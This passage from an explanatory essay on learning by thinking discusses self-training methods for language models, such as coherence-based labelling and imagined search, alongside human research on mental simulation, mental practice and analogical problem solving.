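The researchers tested the method with Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. When the model wrote its own seeds, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency check in step 4, accuracy reached only 77.5%. But simply training on seeds the model was already confident about gave 80.0%. These figures vary by three to five points from run to run, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the check.

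They also gave the model 250 pairs of similar claims, with only one true claim in each pair. For example, one pair had the actress Zendaya growing up in the United States in one claim and in Scotland in the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model called both claims true, the percentage in which it judged both correctly, and its accuracy on single claims.

| What the model trained on | Called both true | Judged both correctly | Accuracy |
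|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 34.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Its own confident seeds | 20.4 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

Adding contradictions to the seeds reduced how often the model accepted both claims in a pair, from 20.4% to 12.0% of pairs, but did not improve its accuracy.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The model must answer related questions correctly with probability at least p, and seeing a correct related answer must make it at least 1/p times as likely to answer the original question correctly. If p is 0.8 and the model is right 40% of the time unaided, a correct related answer must raise that to at least 50%. Training then brings the unaided rate to at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, plus the cases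 where the model is right after seeing a wrong related answer. The gain depends on the model already answering most related questions correctly.

The largest gains came when people supplied the seeds. In a test of the reversal curse, the model correctly named a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent 2.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% of the time after also training on the implications. On two other sets of reversed facts, accuracy with the method was only 10.7% and 15.7%.

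### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement across thousands of claims at once. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they want a way to train models on tasks that people cannot grade reliably. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a model label a set of claims as true or false with no answer key. It looks for the set of labels in which each label is easiest to predict from all the others:

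score = α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

Here α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. If the labels follow a single concept the model has learned, such as whether a sum is correct, the model can predict each label confidently from the others.

1. A program labels a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, and the model predicts the label with the labelled claims in its prompt.
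3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.
4. The program accepts the change if it raises the score. Early in the search it also accepts many changes that lower the score a little, so that it does not get stuck with its random start.
5. After many rounds, in which the program can revise earlier labels, the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

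Meta's Llama 3 judged whether solutions to school math problems were correct with 77.0% accuracy after training on ICM's labels and 78.1% after training on the true ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, its accuracy was 90.9% with ICM's labels and 92.0% with the true ones. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it reached 68.0% after training on ICM's labels and 65.5% after training on labels from paid human raters. Without any fine-tuning, the model often did no better than chance.

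Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results this good, so they ran the method again on a copy of the data without the answers, and one of them replicated the findings independently with another model and new code. They also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a chat assistant. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so the evaluation was not independent.

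The labels add no new information about the right answers, so the gain comes from eliciting what the model already knows. That gain can still be large, as when a model's answer to a question is chosen by a vote among its own attempts. But people wrote the claims, the task wording and the rule about contradictions, which are all outside signals. Some of the test material may also have been in Llama's pretraining data, which Wen and colleagues could not check because Meta has not published that data.

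ICM works only for ideas that come readily to the model. Wen and colleagues made up a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

### Consistent beliefs that are false

Beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be false. Take the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests for it. Labeling both true or both false is consistent. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the first claim and certain that the two are either both true or both false. The probability that both are true is then 0.9, and the probability that both are false is 0.1. But ICM's score measures only how well each label can be predicted from the other, which is perfect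 in both cases, so the correct labels and their opposites get the same score.

Real models are less certain than this, and their leanings usually give the right labels a higher score. When Wen and colleagues began the search with labels that were all wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead use the joint probability of all the answers, which in the example is nine times as high for the right labels as for the wrong ones. They compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

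They argue that such methods work because pretraining has already supplied the supervision. They prove that, among methods that favour easily compressed sets of answers, the best guarantee on accuracy comes from using the probabilities closest to the process that generated the correct answers. In practice, they argue, that means using a pretrained model. The proof covers a learner that also has some correct labels, and they offer only a conjecture for a learner with none. In either case, a model whose pretraining left it with a wrong picture of a subject has a poor basis for choosing between competing sets of answers on that subject.

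The train shows how this can go wrong in deductive closure training. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a dropped ball lands further back. It works out that someone who jumps on a moving train must also land further back, which it thinks only 30% likely. The program compares

both true: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

both false: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The program marks both claims true and trains the model on a falsehood that the model had doubted. If the model had thought the claim about jumping was only 5% likely, the figures would have been 0.045 and 0.095, and the program would have rejected both claims. The outcome depends on which belief the model holds more firmly. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately use their method to train a model on false claims that are consistent with each other.

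Multiplying the probabilities also treats each belief as separate evidence. If the model learned several related claims from pages that share a mistake, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one page, but the program counts it several times.

A model's labels can also follow a real pattern other than the one people asked about. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several ways of getting labels from a model without an answer key. On a set of political statements, nearly all of the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the statement's truth, even when the prompt asked about truth. The labels were consistent with each other because political leaning was the more prominent pattern.

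Despite these failures, a model's tie-breaker can still help against popular mistakes. TruthfulQA consists of questions on which popular belief is often wrong, and ICM nearly matched the true labels there with a large Llama model, though it did somewhat worse with a small one. A large body of text often contains the correction as well as the mistake, and a larger model may have learned better which is right.

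People break ties in much the same way. The adults who revised their answers moved towards the beliefs they were more confident about, which happened to be right. But much of that confidence came from having stood on a moving train or on the spinning Earth, and those memories do not depend on what anyone told them about physics. A model that has learned only from text has no such separate record, although many of the people who wrote the text did. The beliefs people are confident about are not always right, either. The idea of impetus is coherent enough that scholars defended it for centuries, and about four in ten of the adults' first answers in 2020 were still wrong.

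People can also run the experiment by dropping a ball on a train. A developer can give a model a similar way to check its beliefs, such as a physics simulator or a search engine, but these add information from outside the model.

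## Letting the learner practise on imagined events

The children who imagined grains of rice toppling a card treated what they pictured much as if they had seen it. A learner can do the same with many imagined cases, notice what they have in common, and improve much as people do through practice.

### From picturing gears to counting them

Someone who pictures rows of three, four, five and six gears may notice that the last gear turns the same way as the first when the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way when it is even. They can then work out which way the last gear turns in a row of nine as easily as in a row of three.

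Schwartz and Black (1996), in *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules*, traced this change through people's answer times, hand movements, wording and mistakes. People began by picturing the gears, drew a rule from the results, and went back to picturing when a rule failed. The paper treats imagined events as "quasi-empirical evidence", meaning that people imagine an event in place of an experiment they can't run, then look for patterns in the results as if they had observed them. Davies (2002), summarising the experiments, notes that people answered faster and stopped gesturing as they gained experience.

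People can also deduce the rule from the fact that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, which means the first, third and fifth must all turn the same way. But people who get the rule from imagined cases don't know which arrangements of gears it applies to. If they apply it to three gears that all touch each other, they will conclude that the third turns the same way as the first, when in fact the gears jam. They can discover this by picturing the gears again.

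In *Theory Revision and Redescription*, Dixon and Kelley (2007) describe a computer game in which participants aged 8, 12 and 19 predicted which way the last gear in a row would turn. Many traced the push from tooth to tooth along the row, and more than 80% of their answers were right. Some then suddenly stopped tracing and labelled the gears "clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise" instead. Only the last gear ever moved on screen, so the alternation they noticed was in their own tracing. They were most likely to notice it after tracing correctly several times in quick succession, and mistakes did not prompt it. Those who noticed it were also likely to try the same idea on a row of connected balance beams.

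The game told players whether each prediction was right, so they were not learning by thinking alone. Feedback on enough rows could have revealed the odd-even pattern by itself. But the link with recent accurate tracing suggests that players found the pattern in what they had generated.

### Knowledge that appears only in the picture

Picturing a situation can also give people answers that they cannot reach by describing it to themselves. For example, if two glasses have the same height and water level but different widths, and you tilt them at the same speed, the wider one pours first. If both are 12 cm tall with water up to 8 cm, the water has to climb 4 cm to reach the lip, which happens when the tangent of the tilt angle equals 4 cm divided by half the glass's width. That angle is 45° for a glass 8 cm wide (4/4) and about 63° for one 4 cm wide (4/2).

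People do very badly on this question when they answer from what they think they know. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reports that they are almost always right when they close their eyes and tilt an empty or imaginary glass until the imagined water would pour. Their answers from the two methods are not systematically related. People also tilt the glass further if they imagine molasses, and they get the answer wrong if they lie down and hold the glass sideways, because they cannot ignore the real direction of gravity. Hegarty's explanation is that people have tacit knowledge of how liquids behave that emerges only during simulation. This is another case of representational extraction, with the knowledge held in a form close to perception and movement.

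Other evidence suggests that people mentally simulate something like the event. When they judge whether a knob on one gear will meet a groove on the next, they take longer the further the gears have to turn. But they simulate the event in parts rather than all at once. In a system of three pulleys that all move at the same time, they take longest to work out the motion of the last one, and their eyes follow the rope from pulley to pulley. They also combine simulation with rules and beliefs. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz-Rubke et al., 2025) describes mechanical reasoning as a composite skill of this kind, and adds that working on hard mechanical problems can improve people's ability to visualise objects in space for at least a week.

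The knowledge in these simulations usually comes from experience. *The Role of Imagistic Simulation in Scientific Thought Experiments* (Clement, 2009) describes a mathematician thinking aloud about which of two springs stretches more under the same weight. The springs are made of the same wire and have the same number of coils, but one has coils twice as wide. He first felt, with little confidence, that a bigger spring is looser. He then pictured the wire bending, but that implied a spring whose coils spread further apart towards the bottom, which he knew was wrong. After about half an hour he imagined a coil with six straight sides and realised that the wire must twist as well as bend. Next he imagined a square coil, where the twisting was easier to separate from the bending. He pictured twisting a rod in his hands and judged that a longer rod would twist more.

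He was right that the wider spring stretches more, mainly because of twisting. Nobody had told him this, but he applied his experience of handling rods and wires to an object he had never seen. He did not find out that the wider spring stretches about eight times as much, which he could not easily have learned from his experience with rods.

### Imagined meetings with acquaintances

In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from imagined events by the same process as from real ones. Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated how much they liked the last 30. The researchers picked six people the participant felt neutral about, assigned two to a high-reward pair and two to a low-reward pair, and left two out of the task for comparison.

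The participant then completed 96 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, they chose between two people, one from each pair, aiming for the more pleasant scene. A sentence described a meeting with the chosen person, such as a birthday greeting or the return of a borrowed bicycle that was now broken. The participant imagined the meeting for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it was. The meetings were pleasant on 80% of trials for people in the high-reward pair and 30% for people in the low-reward pair. The analysis covers 49 participants, because a fiftieth fell asleep.

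The researchers compared the choices with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from reward. The learner keeps a value Q for each person, meaning how pleasant the next meeting is likely to be, and updates it after each scene:

δ = r − Q

new Q = Q + α × δ

Here r is 1 if the scene was pleasant and 0 if not. The prediction error, δ, is the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate, α, sets how far one scene changes the value. Every value starts at 0.5 because the learner feels neutral. If a learner with α = 0.2 chooses Sally and imagines a pleasant scene, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and Sally's value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the next scene with her is unpleasant, the error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and her value falls to 0.48. Over many trials, her value settles near 0.8 if she is in the high-reward pair and near 0.3 if she is in the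 other. The learner usually chooses whoever has the higher value, with some randomness.

Participants came to prefer the people in the high-reward pair. On a separate rating after the scan, they also liked those people more than before, relative to the two people left out of the task. Their liking for the low-reward pair did not change. Participants who developed a stronger preference in the task tended to show a larger rise in liking (correlation 0.40). The Rescorla-Wagner model explained the choices of 32 of the 49 participants better than four alternatives, one of which was that participants repeated their earlier choices.

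In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the prediction error that the model calculated for each trial. When the error was larger, this region's activity was more closely coupled with activity in an area at the front of the brain that represents familiar people. This fits the idea that the brain learns from imagined and real rewards in the same way, though scans of this kind show only that the activity correlates with the learning.

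It is less clear how much the participants learned by thinking. They supplied the people, but the researchers supplied the scenarios, and those carried the pattern that participants learned. If the chosen person is equally likely to come from either pair, one scenario gives on average

H(0.55) − ½ × [H(0.8) + H(0.3)] ≈ 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19 bits

about which pair it is. A program that only read the sentences could have learned to make the same choices over 96 trials, with no imagination at all.

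The participants generated the scenes and the feelings that went with them, and Dabas and colleagues have two reasons to think that this mattered. Brain activity suggested that participants imagined the scenes vividly, especially for the high-reward pair. Activity in the striatum also fitted a process lasting the whole eight seconds better than a brief response to the sentence. But the study had no group that read about the scenes without imagining them.

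The checker was the participant's own rating of each scene. The gain transferred from the choices to a separate measure of liking, but the researchers took that measure in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted. The participants also liked Sally more for wishing someone a happy birthday, which she had never really done. The experiment shows that imagined events can change what a person values, but not that they teach the person something true. Imagining events can also create false memories.

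### Practising a movement without moving

A pianist who goes through a piece in her head can often play it better afterwards. Psychologists call this mental practice. *Does mental practice still enhance performance?* (Toth, McNeill and colleagues, 2020) defines it as systematically rehearsing a task by imagining the movements without physically making them.

*The effects of imagery interventions in sports*, a meta-analysis, puts the average effect on any sports-related outcome at 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who used imagery did better than about 67% of those who did not. This figure includes effects on motivation and feelings as well as skill. *Sport psychology and performance meta-analyses*, a review of 30 such analyses, reports that Toth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between mental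 practice and performance across 37 studies. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* gives a larger estimate of 0.75, but from only five studies of athletes and with an interval from 0.14 to 1.36.

Physical practice teaches more than imagined practice for the same number of attempts. In *Acquisition and consolidation processes following motor imagery practice* (Ruffino, Truong and colleagues, 2021), people trained on a task of pointing quickly and accurately for 72 trials, either physically or in imagination. Both groups improved, and the physical group improved more, but the imagined group had improved further six hours later. Another group trained physically until it had made the same gain as the imagined group, and its performance got worse with time.

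One explanation is that the brain has a forward model, a circuit that predicts the sensations a movement will cause. *Motor imagery, forward models and the cerebellum* (Miall, 2024), a commentary on this idea, describes the same circuit running during imagined movement, while the command never reaches the muscles. The learner can then compare the model's prediction with the intended result and correct the plan. People build the forward model by moving, because the difference between the expected and actual sensations makes it more accurate.

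If so, imagined practice should help less when there has been little real movement to learn from. People who have lost a limb report less vivid images of moving it. A man who had lacked most bodily sensation for four decades had a poor sense of what imagined movements would feel like, although he could still picture them well. *Physical practice, mental practice or both* (Jiménez Díaz, Chaves Castro and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which mental practice did not improve learning for people new to the task.

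### Dyna

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed a machine version in 1990 and named it Dyna. The agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. In its simplest form, it learns to cross a maze like this:

1. The agent takes a step and observes which square it reaches and whether it earned a reward.
2. It updates its estimate of how good that step was.
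3. It records in the world model that this step from this square led to that result.
4. It picks a step it has taken before, looks up the result in the world model, and updates its estimate as if it had just taken the step again. It does this a set number of times before the next real step.

The update in steps 2 and 4 is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where s is the square, a the step, s′ the next square and r the reward. The part in square brackets is a prediction error like the one for Sally. The difference is that the result now includes the value of the best step from the next square. The factor γ, for example 0.95, makes rewards count for less the further away they are.

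In a corridor of five squares with a reward of 1 at the end, and with α set to 1 for simplicity, the agent's first trip gives a value only to the step from the fifth square, because every earlier step led to a square with a value of zero. On the second trip, the step from the fourth square gains a value of 0.95, and on the next, the step from the third square gains about 0.90. Without imagined steps, the agent needs five trips to learn that setting off down the corridor is worthwhile. But after the first trip, the world model already contains every step, so imagined steps can carry the value back to the start before the agent moves again.

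Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of this in a maze with 47 squares, where the shortest route took 14 steps. On the first attempt, every version of the agent took about 1,700 steps. An agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 attempts to get close to the best route. An agent that took five imagined steps for each real one needed about five attempts, and one that took 50 needed three.

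The imagined steps turned facts about single steps into values that the policy could use directly, much as the driver combined the day with the parking rule. By the data-processing inequality, they added no information about the maze. They helped because the world model contained information that the policy had not yet learned.

The same textbook gives an example of practice on a world model that is wrong. An agent learned a route round one end of a barrier, and then the experimenters opened a shorter route at the other end. The ordinary Dyna agent never found the shorter route because its world model still had a wall there, and the more it practised on that model, the less likely it became to check. A version with a bonus for trying steps it had not taken for a long time got new observations and found the shortcut.

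### Agents that train inside a learned world

A table of squares and steps does not work for a video game or a robot, where the agent almost never sees the same view twice. Later systems use neural networks for the world model, so that it can predict what will happen in situations the agent has not met. Lombrozo compares this with a person who simulates events using an intuitive theory of how things work and then learns from the results.

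Danijar Hafner and colleagues described a leading example, DreamerV3, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). Its world model learns from recorded experience to compress what the agent sees and predict what comes next. The policy then trains inside the world model on imagined sequences about 15 steps long. With the same settings, the system learned more than 150 tasks. It was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Collecting them takes many steps in sequence, such as chopping wood and making tools.

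DreamerV3 kept playing the real game while it trained, so new observations could correct its world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, presented a successor, Dreamer 4, that trained without access to the game. It learned its world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft and trained its policy in imagination. It sometimes obtained diamonds, though in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, and it did better than agents that only imitated the recordings.

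Dreamer 4 resembles the mathematician with his springs more than Dyna does. Dreamer 4 and the mathematician both started with past experience, worked on it without new observations, and became able to do something the experience did not directly show. Dreamer 4's recordings and success signals came from outside, but it improved on imitation by practising in the imagined game.

### Whether a language model can be its own practice ground

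In these systems, the world model learns to predict what happens next from what actually happened, while the policy learns what to do from rewards, so one can be ahead of the other. A language model uses the same weights to choose an action and to imagine its result, so it has no separate store of knowledge to draw on.

But a single set of weights can contain knowledge that a direct answer does not use. The model that knew about the railway and the snow only through altitude, for example, was more accurate in its intermediate steps than in its direct guess. People likewise hold both the knowledge that lets them tilt the glass correctly and the beliefs that give the wrong answer. The value of imagined practice therefore depends on whether the model is more accurate when it imagines the result of an action than when it simply acts.

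Suppose a model picks the better of two actions 60% of the time when it acts directly, and 80% of the time when it first writes out what each would lead to. Training it on the choices it made after imagining the outcomes can bring its direct choices closer to 80%. But if the same misconception affects both kinds of choice, so that it is right 60% of the time either way, the choices it made after imagining are no better to learn from.

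In *ZeroSearch* (2025), Hao Sun and colleagues at Alibaba used imagined searches to train a language model to look up information. A second language model simulated the search engine by writing the documents it returned. With a large enough simulator, the trained model did as well as or better than one trained with a real search engine. But the rewards came from an answer key, and the simulator had the correct answer in its prompt, so a lot of information came from outside the model being trained.

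*SSRL*, by Yuchen Fan and colleagues, removed the second model. A single model wrote the search query, the imagined results and the answer, and the researchers rewarded it for correct answers. This is much closer to imagined practice in people. The model practised search skills, such as splitting a question into parts, and could then use them with a real search engine without further training.

Training still checked the model's answers against an answer key. This could correct bad search habits, but it could not add a missing fact to an imagined document. Nothing in this kind of training corrects the model's picture of the world the way real play corrects DreamerV3's. If the weights contain an outdated fact about a company, the imagined search results will probably contain it too, and the model will practise relying on it. A language model that practises only on its own imagined events is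 in this respect like the Dyna agent that never found the shortcut.

### Whether words can replace pictures

Most of the human evidence concerns non-verbal simulation. Skill at mechanical problems is correlated with spatial ability but not significantly with verbal ability. Holding a visual pattern in memory interferes with solving these problems more than holding words does, and people gesture how the parts move before they describe it. Hegarty concludes that simulation and reasoning from descriptions use different abilities and different memory stores. A language model's written simulation is a description, so this evidence does not necessarily apply to it.

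For some problems this makes no difference. Writing "clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise" fully simulates three gears, because only direction matters. In *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (2024), Wenshan Wu and colleagues had language models draw the state of a grid in text characters after each step of reasoning, which improved their performance on tasks such as finding a route and fitting tiles together. The gain was in-context, but it shows that text can serve some of the purposes that images serve for people.

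Pulley problems are harder for language models. In *LLM world models are mental* (2025), Cole Robertson and Philip Wolff gave models pulley systems written as drawing code. The models' estimates of how much each system reduced the effort of lifting a weight were slightly better than chance, and seemed to depend on counting the pulleys. The models could usually tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts. But when both systems had properly connected ropes and only one passed force to the weight, they did about as well as guessing. Newer models may do better, and a model that knows the relevant formula, such as the one for the tilted glasses, does not need to picture anything.

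A person who has never learned the formula can still close their eyes and imagine tilting the glass, but a model that has learned only from text has no physical experience to draw on. If a developer trained such a model on its own written accounts of how pulleys move, much of its practice would be in using the counting shortcut.

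## Having the learner compare cases and draw analogies

A learner facing a new problem may have seen another with the same structure. A child asked where a tree's knee would be can point to a place on the trunk. Richland and Zhao (2026), in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, break this into steps. The child thinks of where the knee is on a person's body, lines the person up with the tree, and finds the matching place on the tree.

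In what psychologists call structure mapping, the learner aligns the relations within one case with those within another, then uses the alignment to infer something about the less familiar case. A tree and a person look very different, but each has parts at certain heights within a whole, so a child can work out where a tree's knee would be. The inference depends on how well the cases match, and the child's reasoning gives no evidence that trees bend there.

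### The tumour and the fortress

Most experiments on analogy rely on a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their way. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Suppose the tumour dies at a strength of 6 and healthy tissue can stand a strength of 2. Six rays of strength 1 that cross at the tumour deliver 6 there and only 1 along each path. Two of Duncker's 42 participants found this answer, both after prompting from the experimenter.

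Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story about a general that has nearly the same structure:

| The general | The doctor |
|---|---|
| A fortress stands in the centre of a country | A tumour lies inside a patient's body |
| The general wants to capture it with his army | The doctor wants to destroy it with rays |
| The whole army cannot take one road, because it would set off mines | Strong rays cannot take one path, because they would destroy healthy tissue |
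| One small group could not capture the fortress | One weak ray could not destroy the tumour |
| The general divides his army into small groups | *The doctor uses several weak rays* |
| He sends each group to the start of a different road | *The doctor places them around the body* |
| The groups reach the fortress at the same time | *The rays meet at the tumour at the same time* |

The solver has to supply the entries in italics. Once the solver matches the general to the doctor and the army to the rays, each step of the general's plan suggests a step for the doctor.

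The match between the story and the medical problem is not perfect. In the story the mines would destroy the army, while in the medical problem the rays themselves would destroy the healthy tissue. The story also mentions many roads, but the medical problem doesn't mention many paths, so the solver has to add them. People also don't readily think of rays as divisible, and Duncker found that more people solved the problem when he wrote "particles" instead.

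Gick and Holyoak suggest that an analogy works best at a moderate level of detail. Comparing every detail turns up mismatches like the one about the mines, but someone who compares too loosely learns nothing. One participant, for example, could say only that the general had new information, so the doctor might get some too.

### Knowing the story without thinking of it

In one of their experiments, 27 students memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test. The fortress story came between two irrelevant ones. The students then tried the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and did not tell the other 15 this.

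| What the students had | Found the crossing rays |
|---|---|
| No story (a separate experiment) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| The story, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| The story and the hint | 92% (11 of 12) |

Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling on average 32 to 34 of its 43 statements, so the difference between 20% and 92% shows how much it helps to think of using what one already knows. Without the hint, 12 of the 15 students said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of the 15 really noticed the connection.

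These groups were small, and the gap is usually narrower. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the problem without a hint and 76% had solved it after a hint. Pedone et al. (2001) report solution rates of about 10% with no story, 30% with the story and 80% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

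People fail to notice the connection because a new problem mostly reminds them of past cases with similar characters and settings (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009, *Reviving inert knowledge*). A tumour makes people think of hospitals, so they are less likely to recall the fortress story, which has no hospital in it.

### Analogies that carry over a bad idea

Gick and Holyoak also gave some students the general's problem without its solution, so any analogy had to come from the students' own answers. Of the 45 students, 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. Nine of those 22 (41%) went on to suggest rays from different directions, compared with three of the other 23 (13%). The better problem-solvers may have done well on both problems, but most of those who solved both said the first had helped.

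Students carried over bad ideas too. Many suggested that the general send small groups down a single road one after another. Of these, 42% then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the rest. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour.

A version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines had a similar effect. After reading it, 80% of students proposed reaching the tumour by some kind of operation, compared with 43% of the others, although the problem rules operations out. Even a good analogy made people consider fewer alternatives. Students who read the original story offered 1.17 other ideas on average, compared with 2.12 for students who read no story.

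Nobody told the students whether the general's plan suited the doctor. They had to check each idea against the wording of the problem, and some poor ideas passed.

### Comparing two cases

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, looked for ways to help people notice, unaided, that a story's solution also fits a new problem. Reading two stories with the same solution helped. One pair was the fortress story and a story about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Someone who describes what the stories have in common may arrive at a general rule, that many small forces can converge on a target when one large force would do harm. Psychologists call such a rule a schema. Because the schema isn't tied to soldiers or fire, a medical problem can bring it to mind more easily.

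Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing the stories from that of reading them. They gave 77 students either two stories with the converging solution, or one such story and an unrelated one. Half of each group then described how their two stories were alike. The table gives the percentage who solved the tumour problem.

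| What the students did | Before a hint | In total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Read two matching stories and compared them | 47 | 68 |
| Read two matching stories only | 16 | 74 |
| Read one matching story and one unrelated story, and compared them | 16 | 53 |
| Read one matching story and one unrelated story only | 25 | 30 |

Among students with two matching stories, those who compared them were about three times as likely to solve the problem unaided as those who did not. After the hint pointed out the stories, the two groups did about equally well, so comparing seems to have helped students notice that the stories were relevant.

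The benefit did not last. In a second experiment, students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the tumour problem. Without a hint, 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it, as did 10% of those who had not. Among students tested a week later, the figures were 7% and 6%, no better than for people who had read no story. After a hint, 47% and 38% of these students solved it, so many still had the knowledge but had not thought to use it.

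In the second experiment, the students who did not compare the stories summarised them twice, to make the two groups' effort more equal. The first experiment had no such task, so part of the benefit of comparing there may have come from doing more work on the stories.

Catrambone and Holyoak did get people to solve the problem unaided after a week by giving them three stories, detailed questions that drew attention to the solution, and a reworded problem that stressed what it shared with the stories. Each of these adds information from the researchers. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, a page in a database of replications, lists one replication of the 1983 study. That replication confirmed that adding a written statement of the principle helps people who have read two stories, but the statement is also outside help.

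Comparison also helps people learn more practical material. In 2003, Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson used pairs of written cases to teach people negotiating strategies. People who compared the two cases were more likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation than people who studied the same cases one at a time.

The 2009 paper by Gentner and colleagues comes closer to learning by thinking alone, because learners drew partly on their own memories. People who compared two negotiations supplied by the researchers were better at recalling events from their own lives that had worked the same way.

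Comparing can also reveal a pattern that nobody has pointed out. Lombrozo describes a 2019 study by Brian Edwards and colleagues in which people saw pictures of two groups of robots. Those who listed the similarities and differences between the groups were more likely than a control group to find a subtle rule that separated the two groups without exception. She suggests that the comparison led people to represent the robots' features differently.

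### Asking a model to recall related problems

Language models can also fail to use a useful method they have learned. In 2023, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues introduced analogical prompting, which prompts a model to recall related problems before solving a new one.

1. The prompt contains the new problem and a request for several relevant problems that differ from each other.
2. The model writes these problems and explains how to solve each one.
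3. It then solves the new problem, with its own examples in view.

Suppose the problem is how many handshakes take place if 12 people each shake hands once with everyone else. The model might recall that if eight teams each play every other team once, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 games. People correspond to teams and handshakes to games, so the answer is 12 × 11 / 2 = 66.

Lombrozo reports that three to five examples worked best, and that the method beat the leading ways of prompting on a range of mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, though not always by much. These gains were measured on 2023 models. Newer models write long chains of reasoning without being asked, and can recall a similar problem while doing so.

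Analogical prompting is closer to learning by thinking than most of the experiments on people, because the researchers do not write the examples. The request is also the same for every problem, so it gives no clue about which example would help. Gick and Holyoak, by contrast, gave their students the hint that the answer lay in one of three stories.

It is less clear that the models gained by drawing an analogy. If they did, recalling a relevant problem should help more than recalling an irrelevant one. Chengwei Qin and colleagues tested this in *Relevant or Random* (2024) by having models write unrelated examples instead of relevant ones. On some tasks the unrelated examples worked as well or better, and examples from biology raised scores on school mathematics problems. The correctness of the examples mattered most. Writing any well-solved example may lead a model to work more carefully,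 much as starting with the word "Alright" helped the model that Zhang and colleagues tested. By contrast, an irrelevant story did not help Gick and Holyoak's students.

### Training on variants of a problem

Analogical prompting gives only an in-context gain, so a developer who wants it to last has to train the model on what it wrote.

In 2025, Xiao Liang and colleagues did something similar with a method called SvS. During reinforcement learning, the model takes problems it often gets wrong, finds one of its own correct solutions, and uses it to write a new version of the problem with the same answer. The handshake problem might become one about 12 cities with a direct road between each pair. The model then practises on both versions. Liang and colleagues reported that this raised the share of competition problems the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts, compared with ordinary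 reinforcement learning. This suggests that the method helped the model solve some problems that had been beyond its reach, as well as solve others more often.

The gain lasts, but answers are still checked against the original answer key. A new version of a problem with the same answer adds no information to the key, so any extra benefit must come from practising the same relations in different settings, as people do when they compare two stories. However, the model may accidentally change the problem. If it writes that some of the cities have no road between them, the original answer of 66 is no longer right, and training would penalise correct reasoning.

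### People and models on the same unfamiliar games

Few studies record people and models drawing analogies on the same task. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. They also collected the published reasoning of language models on the same 25 games.

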